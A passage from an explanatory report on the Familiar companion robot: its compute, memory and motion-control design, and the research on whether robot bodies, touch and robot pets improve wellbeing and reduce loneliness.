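Suppose the robot expresses each decision in 20 tokens, enough for a short instruction such as "go to the guardian, nuzzle the left hand, then look towards the bedroom". The smaller model would need at least 0.44 seconds on the Orin Nano and 0.15 seconds on the AGX Orin. The larger one would need about 1.5 seconds even on the AGX Orin, which is too slow for a goal that changes once a second.

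Real speeds would be lower because the model has to process its input before it can answer, and a single camera image can be hundreds of tokens. Speech recognition and the motion model presumably also run on the same computer. The company could save time by having the model choose a one-token code from a fixed list of goals. Processing the input would then take up most of the second.

Power is a further constraint. Nvidia's versions draw about 7 to 60 watts, depending on the model and setting. A computer that drew 15 watts for 16 waking hours would use 240 watt-hours, about four times what a typical laptop battery holds, and the motors would need more. To be always awake, as Angle promises, the robot must therefore recharge often, run software that does less when nothing is happening, or both.

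A larger model on a remote server would avoid most of these limits. The vacuum cleaner that Davis tested sends spoken commands to Google's Gemini model in the cloud, which lets it handle a request to vacuum one room and then mop another. Familiar Machines & Magic says it runs the AI on the robot to shorten delays and strengthen privacy, but this makes the robot less capable. Familiar could well benefit from a large model's better grasp of what people mean, although it does not talk and so has no use for the model's knowledge of history or chemistry.

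The company's position should improve as small models keep getting better. Its announcement calls the model "custom", while Angle told TechRadar that the robot would use a mix of in-house and third-party models. Both would be true if the company took another developer's model and trained it further on the stories. It could then replace the underlying model whenever a better one appeared. But a software update can't increase the memory bandwidth of a robot already sold, so the choice of computer will limit the first Familiars for as long as they last.

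### Memory and learning

The company promises a relationship that develops over years, which requires the robot to remember. Angle has said it has "memory formation", and the announcement lists memory among the model's inputs, but neither explains what the robot stores or for how long.

Finding the right notes is likely to be harder than storing them. If the robot wrote a 50-word note about every waking hour, it would have about 5,800 notes after a year, or 290,000 words, which is only a couple of megabytes of text. But a small model could not read 290,000 words every second, so another program would have to pick out the few notes that matter at the time. At midnight, the useful ones might be the guardian's usual bedtime and last night's push. A note that the guardian's sister is having an operation tomorrow would matter more than either, and a program that looked only for notes about phones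 and bedtimes would miss it.

Mistaken memories could also lead the robot to make bad decisions later, for example if it once confuses a guest with its guardian or records a bad week as a normal routine. Unlike a talking assistant, the Familiar cannot tell people what it remembers, so guardians would need another way to inspect and delete its memories, perhaps an app.

The company has not said what changes inside the robot when it learns from reactions. The model probably stays the same while the notes and a set of adjustable preferences change. For example, the robot might keep a score for each way of getting attention and lower the score for pawing when someone responds with a push. Changing the model's parameters through full training is less likely, because standard methods take roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters would need 48 GB, which only the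 largest Jetson Orin could hold. Engineers can also train a small add-on to a model, which takes far less memory.

Accounts of how the Familiar learns offline are not entirely consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum, the robot runs fine without the internet and loses access only to new features. Angle told Business Insider that a cloud connection also "lets its behavior take better advantage of what it has learned" and adapt over time. If so, a guardian who keeps the robot offline may get one that adapts less well, and Renfrew regards adaptation as the main difference between a Familiar and other objects people grow fond of.

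Angle told IEEE Spectrum that within a few days the robot will have worked out its role in the home, whether that is calling people to dinner or curling up beside them in front of the television. In that time it can learn when a household eats, but not a weekly pattern such as a night shift every Thursday, which it would have seen at most once.

The emotional state is the least documented part of the system. It could be as simple as a few stored numbers, such as levels of excitement and tiredness, that rise and fall with events and make some goals more likely than others. Excitement might jump when the guardian comes home and fade over the next half hour. This would keep the robot from changing its behaviour too abruptly, such as greeting someone excitedly and falling asleep a second later.

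MiRo, a small companion robot that its makers presented in 2017, already has a control system modelled on animal brains. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) cites MiRo in setting out a vision for using current robot-learning techniques to reproduce the behaviour that underlies an animal's daily life. Researchers were still proposing in September 2026 how to do something close to what Angle plans to sell in 2027. Companies sometimes get ahead of published research, but there is not yet a standard method that Angle's company could adopt.

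### From a goal to moving legs

Angle's design has layers because a goal that changes once a second is too slow to keep a robot on its feet or clear of obstacles. Something that falls from a height of 30 centimetres reaches the floor in about a quarter of a second. A robot moving at a normal human walking pace of 1.4 metres per second covers more than a metre between one goal and the next, which is enough to walk into a table. The multimodal model therefore decides what to do, while faster programs handle obstacles and balance.

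The behaviour tree sits between the two. In the midnight example, the goal of coaxing the guardian towards bed might have three branches: get close, get attention and lead the way. If a coffee table blocks the direct route, the robot tries going around it without changing its goal. If the guardian pushes the robot away twice, the branch fails and the tree sends the robot to lie down. Engineers like behaviour trees because they can read one to see what the robot will do next, which they cannot do with the inside of a neural network.

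The motion model at the bottom comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers usually train such a model in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies of the robot can fall over without damaging a real one. They score each attempt on things like staying upright, moving at the requested speed and using little energy. They also vary the simulated floor, weight and motor strength so that the model learns to cope with differences between the simulation and the real machine. This training makes cheap motors usable, because a model trained with loose gears can compensate for the play in an inexpensive motor's gears.

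Disney has published the best evidence that the method works for robot characters. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-legged robot that performs for audiences. Animators create its movements, and reinforcement learning teaches it to carry them out without falling. During a show, an animation engine blends several animations into a stream of commands for the robot. The robot can therefore look curious or pleased while it walks, which the Familiar also needs to do.

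In Disney's system, a human operator decides what the character does, whereas the Familiar has to make those decisions using its multimodal model, memories and behaviour engine. Disney's results are therefore strong evidence for the bottom layer of Angle's design but almost none for the layers above it. The Familiar's debut was also limited as evidence for those upper layers, because an operator controlled some of what the audience saw.

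*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Disney robot, a walking version of the snowman from *Frozen*. Small motors in its thin neck have to move a large head, and its soft costume traps their heat. The researchers fed the motors' temperatures into the motion model and rewarded it for keeping them within bounds. The robot's feet also hit the ground loudly, so the researchers rewarded quieter steps, which noticeably reduced the noise.

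The Familiar is likely to have problems with both heat and noise, because a plush coat covers its motors and computer, and it is supposed to walk around at night near people who may be asleep. If each stride covered 50 centimetres, it would need almost three strides a second to keep up with a person, which could be loud on a wooden floor. The Olaf project suggests that the company can reduce noise and heat through training as well as hardware, although quieter or cooler movement may also be slower.

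Disney's Olaf robot has separate motion models for walking and standing. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the Familiar has a "unified" one, which would have to cover standing up, walking, stretching and patting someone with a paw. A single model avoids awkward transitions, such as a pause each time the robot stops walking, but it is harder to train because improving one movement can make another worse. But four legs are easier to balance on than two, so the Familiar's walking may be a simpler problem than Olaf's.

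Price no longer seems to be a fundamental obstacle to this kind of control. *Microduck is a robot built to fall down* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a two-legged robot that the AI company Hugging Face announced in August 2026 for $399. It comes with a simulation in which owners can train it by reinforcement learning, and videos show it getting up after lying flat on its back. But Microduck is only 10 inches tall and weighs 1.7 pounds. A robot the size of a bulldog needs much stronger motors and hits the floor much harder when it falls.

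### What the body can and cannot do

The Familiar's 23 degrees of freedom are split between walking and expression. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with no face or tail, has 12, three for each leg. If the Familiar's legs are similar, 11 remain for the neck, tail, ears, brow and eyelids. Most of those motors would not help it walk. Spending money on them is unusual for a walking robot, but it makes sense if people will buy the Familiar for its expressions.

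Angle told TechRadar that robots usually have hard shells because "putting a fuzzy skin on them is an incredible challenge". The company machine-knits Familiar's coat in three dimensions and can specify digitally where it should be thick and pleasant to stroke and where it should let air through to cool the parts underneath. Some of the technique came from the shoe industry, which already knits complicated shapes in large numbers. The prototype's white and tan colouring is an early choice, and Angle expects to offer other colours.

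Angle says the robot can walk outside at a person's normal pace in dry weather, and that it should weigh less than a dog of the same size. A low weight would help guardians lift the robot, since it may ask to be picked up. It would also reduce the force of a fall.

Morgan Pope told IEEE Spectrum that the robot has a low centre of gravity and that, if someone cuts the power, it "collapses downward safely rather than tipping over". This is a sound approach on a level floor, because many legged robots need power to stay up, and one that folds in place is less dangerous to a toddler than one that topples. Soft rubber, padding and fur cover the body, so a leg that hits someone should not do much harm.

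A robot that goes limp at the top of a staircase may still fall down it. The company has not mentioned stairs in its published descriptions of how the robot walks. A reader who asked about them below Crowe's article, noting that Roombas at least avoided them, received no answer there. The Familiar's rangefinders could probably detect a drop as Roombas do, but until the company shows otherwise, the safer assumption is that the robot will stay on one floor and could not lead its guardian to a bedroom upstairs.

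People can also fall over the robot, for example when it comes up quietly to someone's feet in a dark room. This is a particular concern for older adults, one of the groups the company hopes to sell to. The robot could reduce the risk by keeping still while someone stands up, or by staying to one side as they walk. The company has not said whether it has trained the robot to do either.

The robot's paws can pat a person, but the company has not described any way for it to grip or carry things, such as a blanket or a phone. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that it is "not a precise robotic entity in its motion or dexterity". Limited dexterity suits a product that does no chores, and it reduces the number of motors and the risk of injury. Because the robot cannot handle objects, it can only achieve things through people's responses to it.

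### What the company has not published

Familiar Machines & Magic has not disclosed how many parameters its model has, which version of the Jetson Orin it runs on, or how quickly the whole system reacts. It has not released the training stories or described any recordings of real people it used alongside them, so outsiders cannot check whether the stories include, for example, people with disabilities, households with several generations, or homes where people are normally awake at midnight.

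There are no published error rates for any stage. The company could measure several fairly easily, such as how often the robot misidentifies a person, misjudges whether someone is busy, or loses a guardian it is following. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the robot is "going to get some of it right", but did not say how much.

Because the robot makes decisions so often, even a low error rate could be noticeable. At one decision a second, it would make 14,400 in a four-hour evening. If one in a thousand led to an unwelcome action, the guardian would experience about 14 that evening. The true number could be much lower, since most decisions will be to carry on as before and errors are likely to come in clusters. Even so, a figure such as "99.9 per cent accurate" would mean little unless the company also said what it was counting.

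Tests in homes would be more informative than any of these measurements, because a laboratory with a sofa, a phone and a volunteer can't show how a tired person responds after three months with the robot, when they know exactly what it is trying to get them to do. The company has not said whether any Familiars have lived with people outside its own staff, or how many.

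## Whether a physical body does more than a screen

Even if every part of that system works, a walking robot costs far more to make than an app, so the company needs the robot's body to achieve something a screen cannot. Familiar Machines & Magic argues in its press release that physical AI "outperforms screens" at emotional work because people "respond more strongly to physical presence". It adds that chatbots, which many people use for emotional support, are "often less effective and beneficial for their users". The release cites no study for either statement. Angle also told Crowe about research, not named in the article, suggesting that screens do not solve loneliness. He said that with physical interaction "you get a physiological response that you don't get with a screen".

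Researchers have studied this question for decades. Matarić, one of the company's advisers, co-wrote *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review that treats greater social presence, roughly the sense of being with someone, as a main purpose of a well-designed robot body. The research supports part of the company's claim, but the effects depend on how researchers define "physical presence" and what they compare it with.

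### The plate-of-glass test

Angle's test for whether a device needs a body is to imagine a plate of glass between you and the device. If the glass would change nothing, the device should be a screen. The table applies this test to four cases, assuming that sound can pass through the glass.

| Case | What the glass would change | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A video call with a friend | Nothing, because the friend is already behind glass | A screen is enough |
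| A robot that sits on a desk and talks | Very little, if people only watch and listen to it | It should be a screen |
| A robot that nudges people and that people stroke | Neither could touch the other | It needs a body |
| A real dog seen through a window | Nobody could stroke or walk it, but it could still see its owner and wag its tail | It needs a body, although some of its appeal survives the glass |

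The test is good at identifying robots whose bodies do little, which might include talking desk robots such as the weight-loss coach Autom. It also captures the value of touch and of acting in a shared space, such as leading someone to the door or lying across their feet. The result for the Familiar is mixed. Behind glass, it couldn't give the nudge meant to end an evening of scrolling, but the guardian could still see its excited greeting and worried brow. By Angle's standard, an animated bear on a tablet could do some of what the robot's facial motors are for.

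Most people would not consider a dog at the window equivalent to a film of a dog, because the real dog is there, it reacts to them, and they could let it in. The test misses this difference because it is based on the assumption that a screen can supply anything that passes through glass.

A screen suits a video call, but the call may still be worse than a visit. 24/7 Space News reports on a review of 1,158 studies, which found that people were less engaged and had weaker positive emotional responses when they communicated through devices than when they met face to face. Those studies were about contact between people, so experiments with robots are a better guide to the Familiar.

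### A body, a shared room and something to touch

"Physical presence" combines having a body, being in the same room as someone, and being touchable. Researchers can test each of these separately. They can measure the effect of a body by comparing a real robot on video with an animated character on a similar screen. They can measure the effect of sharing a room by comparing a robot in the room with live video of the same robot. They can measure the effect of touch by comparing people who stroke a robot with people who only sit near it.

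*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works comparing physical robots with virtual characters. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen, either on video or as a virtual version. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But when both appeared on screens, people responded no differently to physical robots than to virtual characters. This suggests that a body matters mainly because it allows a robot to be in the room.

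Li assessed the direction of the effects but did not combine their sizes. The survey is therefore good evidence that a robot's being in the room tends to help, but it does not show whether a buyer would notice the difference at home.

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* describes one such experiment, in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an unusual request. Persuading a tired person to leave the sofa is closer to that request than to a greeting, so the Familiar's body may help more with coaching than with the warm greetings that feature prominently in Angle's descriptions of it.

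*Appearance* (2021) describes a 2008 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues with four versions of a robot: one in the room, a life-size video projection of it, a life-size projection of a virtual version, and the virtual version on a computer screen. People's responses generally became less favourable in that order. They responded better to the video of the real robot than to the life-size virtual one, so having a body may matter a little even on a screen, although Li's broader survey found no such difference. The computer screen also made the character smaller, so some of a robot's advantage over a phone could come from its size.

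These results count against the plate-of-glass test. Live video preserves most of what would pass through a sheet of glass, yet people treated a robot in the room differently than one on video.

Newer meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, give a better estimate of the advantage. They report it as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

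*Social robots* (De Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) combined 78 studies of learning with 4,819 participants. Robots had an effect size of 0.75 compared with no training, but only 0.20 compared with tablets, laptops and other virtual interfaces. An effect of 0.20 means the average person taught by a robot would score higher than about 58 per cent of those taught by a screen, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

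The robot's body may not explain all of that advantage. In three of the four studies where robots most outperformed a screen, the robot also had more interactive functions or gave better feedback. The results also varied widely, and in some earlier experiments a physical robot hindered learning, perhaps by distracting people. De Winter and colleagues excluded emotional outcomes, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether a body helps with emotional work.

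*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* is closer to what the company wants to do. Physical robots improved children's social and emotional skills with an effect size of 0.33, compared with 0.23 for virtual robots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysis had 158 results for physical robots and only eight for virtual ones, whose plausible range was −0.15 to 0.61. That is too little data on virtual robots to establish that physical ones are better, or that the two are equally good.

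### What touch adds

Two controlled experiments at Ben-Gurion University in Israel measured the effects of touch with the robot seal Paro. The participants were healthy adults whose average age was about 25. A device heated a patch of skin on each participant's forearm, and the participant rated the pain from 0 to 10.

In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020) tested 83 people in sessions of about an hour. Sixty-three rated their pain before meeting Paro, while touching it, and while it was active nearby but not being touched. The order of the last two varied. The other 20 rated their pain three times without ever meeting the robot.

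| Average pain rating | Before | Paro nearby, no touch | Touching Paro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild heat | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Strong heat | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| **People who never met Paro** | **First rating** | **Second rating** | **Third rating** |
| Strong heat | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

For strong heat, touching Paro lowered the rating by one point more than having it nearby did, an effect size of roughly 0.4. For mild heat, only touching Paro lowered the rating significantly from the first one.

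In the bottom row, strong pain also fell by about a point in people who had only read an article about the astronomer Maria Mitchell. They may have relaxed, or their first ratings may have been unusually high by chance. The fall with Paro nearby was no larger, so its presence alone probably did little for strong pain. This estimate is rough because the comparison group had only 20 people. A robot seems to be more persuasive just by being in the room, but reducing pain appears to require touch.

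The experiment is also relevant to Angle's remark about a physiological response. The researchers tested people's saliva for oxytocin, a hormone involved in stress and social bonding. Levels fell from 29.0 to 23.1 picograms per millilitre in the Paro group and barely changed in the other group. The fall surprised the researchers because affectionate contact between close partners, or between parents and infants, can raise oxytocin. They suggested that arriving at an unfamiliar laboratory had raised people's levels and that Paro then helped them relax.

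This is plausible, but they could also have presented a rise as a welcome sign of bonding, so the hormone result is weak evidence that the robot comforted people. The experiment also did not include a screen, so it cannot show that the response is one "you don't get with a screen".

The evidence on mood is weaker still. After a ten-minute period, average happiness rose from 5.6 to 6.3 out of 10 in the Paro group and fell from 5.6 to 5.2 in the comparison group. But only half of the Paro group spent those ten minutes with the robot, while the rest read the same article as the comparison group. At the end, while everyone in the Paro group was touching the robot, their average was 5.9, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

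In a second experiment, reported in *Interaction Matters*, Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek (2022) tested whether Paro's responses matter or stroking something soft is enough. Sixty people spent five minutes getting to know the robot and then touched it during the pain test. It was switched on for half of them and off for the rest, who were not told that it had any robotic features.

Mild pain fell by 1.3 points with Paro on and 0.2 with it off, an effect size of about 0.65. Strong pain fell similarly in both groups. Stress ratings fell from 2.9 to 1.8 with the robot on and from 2.5 to 2.3 with it off, but the difference between those changes was not significant.

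This result is encouraging for the company because a responsive robot had an effect that a motionless one did not. However, Paro's responses are simple. When someone pets it, it moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. If that is enough to reduce mild pain, the result gives no reason to think that a Familiar's generative AI would reduce it further.

Some of the benefit may come from the fur alone. People rated the switched-off Paro about as pleasant to touch as the working one. With the switched-off robot, strong pain fell by 1.8 points in people who especially liked touching it and by 0.4 in the rest. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* (Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues, 2020) also notes that touch from inanimate objects may be calming. An ordinary plush toy would be a much cheaper way to get that part of the effect.

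In these experiments people touched the robot, but it did not reach out to them, a point *A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear* makes about the 2020 experiment. The Familiar, by contrast, nuzzles and pats people. Someone who enjoys stroking a robot may not enjoy being patted by it while reading, and the Paro experiments do not help predict which reaction would be more common.

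The broadest analysis of touch, *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. In adults, touch involving objects or robots had an effect size of 0.34 on mental health outcomes such as anxiety and low mood, compared with 0.58 for touch from another person. For physical outcomes such as pain and blood pressure, the effects were similar, at 0.56 for objects or robots and 0.51 for people.

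These results suggest that touching something non-human can help people feel better, though less than human touch does. Only 14 of the 85 studies of adults and children involved objects or robots, and the analysis grouped the two together, so 0.34 is not an estimate for robots alone. Participants also knew whether they were receiving touch, which can influence how they rate their feelings. Packheiser and colleagues found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

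### From a few minutes to several years

The company promises a relationship that deepens over years, while people in the Paro experiments had only a few minutes with the robot. The studies that Packheiser and colleagues combined typically had longer contact. The medians for adults were four sessions, 20 minutes per session and 2.3 days between sessions, which amounts to about 80 minutes of touch over a week. A guardian who stroked a Familiar for half an hour a day would pass that total on the third day.

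In the same analysis, each additional session was associated with an increase of 0.02 in the effect size, which suggests that touch keeps working after the first few sessions. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a daily session for a year would add 7.3, nearly ten times what researchers usually call a large effect. Longer sessions did not help more, and they were associated with smaller reductions in cortisol, a stress hormone. Having a robot available all evening may therefore provide little more comfort than stroking it for ten minutes.

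The analysis did not include long-term outcomes. Laboratory results may reflect the novelty effect, which de Winter and colleagues note typically fades quickly in education. However, Geva and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Paro's effects on mood lasted throughout a year of use, so the benefit does not necessarily disappear with familiarity. Trials with lonely or older people are a better test of whether it lasts than a laboratory experiment on healthy young adults.

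The comparison with chatbots has even less support. *The virtual and the physical* distinguishes systems with no body, such as speech interfaces, from virtual characters and physical robots. Li's survey compared robots with virtual characters, but many chatbots have no visible form. The survey also appeared in 2015, years before ChatGPT, and the on-screen systems that did worse than robots in the experiments it covered could not converse the way chatbots now do.

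None of the experiments described here compares a silent, furry robot with a current chatbot. Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret because the two differ in many ways. A chatbot can discuss a divorce, remember the children's names and be used on the train, while the Familiar can lie beside someone on the sofa. If people with a Familiar felt better after six months than chatbot users did, the reason could be its touch, its company, or the absence of bad advice.

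A more informative trial would have at least four groups. The first would live with a working Familiar and the second with one that was switched off. The third would use a chatbot on a phone, and the fourth would use the same chatbot through a Familiar's body, if the company were willing to build a version that talks. Comparing the first two groups would show what the robot's behaviour adds to the effect of its furry body, and comparing the last two would show what a body adds to conversation.

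## Whether robot pets reduce loneliness

Many people who buy a Familiar will want it for company, so one test of the robot is whether it makes them less lonely. Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they need, in number or quality. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) note in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that people can feel lonely even when others surround them. A resident of a busy nursing home, for example, may be very lonely. Being alone is different because an observer could measure it by counting the people someone lives with or sees in a week. A widow with two close friends may live alone without being lonely.

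A robot might therefore reduce loneliness without changing how many people someone sees.

### What a loneliness score means

Most trials of companion robots use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People answer 20 questions on a four-point scale from "never" to "always", and the total runs from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. A fall of three points is the same as moving one step on three answers, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely".

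Loneliness scores typically have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so an effect size of 0.5 is roughly five points. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) used seven points as a meaningful difference between groups when planning a trial in Tokyo, based on the result of an earlier trial of Paro, the robot seal. This is a useful yardstick, but it does not come from asking people how large a change they would notice in their lives.

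### Trials in care homes

Marian Banks and her colleagues compared a robot dog with a living one by dividing 38 residents of three long-term care facilities in St. Louis into three groups, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. One group had weekly half-hour visits from Sparky, a trained therapy dog, the second had similar visits from Sony's robot dog, Aibo, and the third had no visits. After seven weeks, both visited groups felt less lonely than the group without visits, with no statistical difference between the dog and the robot, according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008).

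This does not show that Aibo was as good as Sparky at reducing loneliness. With about 13 people in each group, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 11 points on the UCLA scale, so the living dog could have been considerably better without their noticing. The third group had no visits, so some of the improvement may have come from having something to look forward to each week. Banks had adopted and trained Sparky herself, so any bias she had probably did not favour the robot.

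Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) used a better comparison in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*. They randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care facility to hour-long sessions with Paro, twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the facility's normal activities at those times. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. Murayama and Takase took their seven points from this trial.

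Several reviews have pooled such trials, with quite different results. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) combined the Aibo and Auckland trials and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.51. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 1.24 to an increase of 0.22, so the robots may have made no difference. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a reduction of 1.17 from robot pets, also based on only two studies.

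*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), the largest of these analyses, combined 19 studies of older people using several kinds of robot, including voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.59, or about six points on the UCLA scale. The paper reports 1,083 participants but appears to count 125 people twice, because it treats two follow-up surveys of the same group as separate samples.

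In the eight studies with a control group, the average reduction was larger, at 0.88. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous studies better capture the true effect, but the setting could explain the difference equally well. Seven of the eight studies took place in nursing homes, dementia centres or a hospital, where robots reduced loneliness more than in people's own homes. One Turkish hospital study, with only 18 patients in each group, also had a far larger effect than the rest and supplied four of the 20 results from controlled studies.

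Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true average is probably below 0.59. They argue that the lopsided pattern may be natural, since a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. That would explain why no studies show large increases in loneliness, but not why so few small studies show little or no change.

Robot pets did no better or worse than humanoids or voice assistants, and newer studies did not report larger effects than older ones. Angle says the Familiar became possible only with very recent AI, so he might expect better technology to help. The comparison between robot pets and voice assistants provides little evidence for or against that view, because it was so imprecise that either could be better by a full standard deviation.

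Some researchers now treat Paro's benefits as settled. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, from 2026, describes a month-long trial in Japanese group homes for people with dementia. The trial compared one hour a week with Paro to three hours, and had no untreated group because so many earlier studies had supported the robot. This design can show whether more time with Paro is better than less, but not whether Paro is better than a cheaper alternative.

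### How much the robotics add

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative test of a cheaper alternative, a trial involving 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers assigned whole facilities, rather than individuals, to each group, which made people less likely to come across another group's seal.

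Residents of nine facilities spent 15 minutes with Paro, a robotic seal, three times a week for ten weeks. Residents of ten others had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotics the researchers had disabled, which made it a plush toy. The remaining nine facilities continued their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal and left, so that residents responded to the seal rather than to a person. Other assistants later coded video recordings for signs of attention, emotion and agitation.

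The table gives the effect sizes after ten weeks wherever there was a significant difference. A dash means that there was none.

| Outcome | Paro compared with the toy | Paro compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Positive talk | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Less time with a neutral expression | – | 0.18 | 0.20 |
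| More pleasure | – | 0.20 | – |
| Less agitation, on video | – | 0.12 | – |
| Less agitation, as rated by staff | – | – | – |

The robotics clearly made people look at the seal more, and they talked somewhat more too, but it was not clear that the robotics improved their mood or calmed them. In the first week, people with the working Paro showed much more pleasure than people with the toy, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may serve well where a Paro, at about £5,000, is too expensive.

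The robotics may have contributed to mood. Paro produced more pleasure than usual care, while the toy did not clearly do so. But the direct comparison between Paro and the toy was imprecise, so the robotics could account for most of Paro's advantage or none of it. In the laboratory experiments on pain described earlier, a working Paro helped healthy young adults more than a switched-off one in some respects.

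The trial is also a limited guide to the Familiar. People attended about 26 sessions on average, or six and a half hours with the seal over ten weeks. An owner could spend that long with a home robot in the first weekend. Paro also cannot follow a person around or learn a household's habits the way Angle describes the Familiar doing, and these abilities may be what set a robot apart from a toy.

Moyle and colleagues did not measure loneliness, which is the most important gap. The trials that did measure it compared robots against no visits, normal activities or nothing at all. None of the trials described here compared loneliness between people with a working robot pet and people with the same pet switched off, so nobody knows how much of the reduction in care homes came from the robotics. The robotics may account for most of it, or a plush seal with regular visits might have reduced loneliness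 nearly as much.

### Inexpensive cats and dogs

Joy for All sells robot cats and dogs that move, make sounds, and cost far less than a Paro. They are probably the closest thing to a Familiar that many older people already have at home. New York State's ageing office has given tens of thousands of robot pets to lonely older adults, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *These adorable, animatronic pets are helping seniors combat loneliness*.

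The main study of these pets in people's own homes is *Reducing Loneliness Among Older Adults With Animatronic Pets* (Tkatch, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Older people whom an earlier survey had identified as lonely chose an animatronic cat or dog. By the second survey, their loneliness had fallen, and their sense of purpose and mental well-being had improved. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (Koh, Ang and Casey, 2021) found only one study of such pets that had measured loneliness with a scale. In that study, loneliness fell after one month, and the improvement lasted through a second month.

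The study had no control group, so its results call for caution. It also began with people who had recently reported being lonely. Such people tend to score somewhat better the next time even if nothing has changed (regression to the mean), because some of them first answered during an unusually bad period. Only 63 per cent of participants completed the second survey and 48 per cent the third, and people who disliked the pet or had stopped using it were probably less likely to reply.

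The study's backers also had a stake in the result. Its researchers worked for the health companies Optum and UnitedHealthcare and for AARP Services, part of the American organisation for older people. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Hudson, Ungar and colleagues, 2020) describes the project as a collaboration that included Joy for All.

*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled trial in which too few residents answered the loneliness questions for the researchers to analyse the responses. Four homes in Cornwall, England, each received a robot cat and a robot dog, while four other homes carried on as before. After four months, symptoms such as anxiety, apathy and delusions had fallen in the homes with pets and risen slightly in the others, but the staff who rated those symptoms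 knew which homes had the pets. The trial began in January 2020, and the pandemic disrupted much of it.

Bradwell and colleagues also describe a hospital trial in which 80 older patients received a robot pet for their stay and 80 received 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets were less lonely and had fewer falls and less delirium. This is one of the few trials to compare a robot with human company, but the comparison was uneven because the pets stayed by the bed all day and the student's visits were short.

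### A trial with people who live alone

Murayama and Takase's Tokyo trial is one of the best tests of a companion robot in private homes. They recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. They randomly assigned 36 people to receive a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks and 37 to wait. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

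| Average UCLA score | Before | After four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the robot | 41.2 | 37.4 | −3.7 |
| Waiting | 39.3 | 38.9 | −0.6 |

(The changes are the ones that Murayama and Takase report, and they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages.)

The robot therefore reduced loneliness by about 3.1 points more than waiting did, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.9. The effect size was roughly 0.3, and the reduction was less than half the seven points the researchers had hoped for. They suggest that Japanese people may be less inclined to report loneliness, or that robots help less outside care homes. Participants knew whether they had a robot, which could have influenced their answers.

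The result is weak evidence about AI, because people wrote most of the robot's conversation. When someone spoke to BOCCO emo, a trained operator received the message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automated robots too, but several participants valued the exchanges because it felt like they were talking to a person. The Familiar would have no human operator, and it does not talk.

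Other recent studies are smaller or harder to interpret. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, from September 2026, describes improvements among 15 single older adults who met repeatedly with Lovot, a soft robot on wheels, but the study had no comparison group. The review also covers a study of Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot, in which some users became slightly less lonely, but the change was not significant. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, another 2026 review, found only three studies of pet robots, all with favourable results. One involved a robot parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up.

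### ElliQ and the 95 per cent figure

ElliQ is a talking tabletop companion for older people that looks a little like a lamp. It starts conversations, plays games, makes video calls and reminds people to take their medicine. Angle sits on the board of its maker, Intuition Robotics, so he has an interest in how people judge ElliQ as well as the Familiar.

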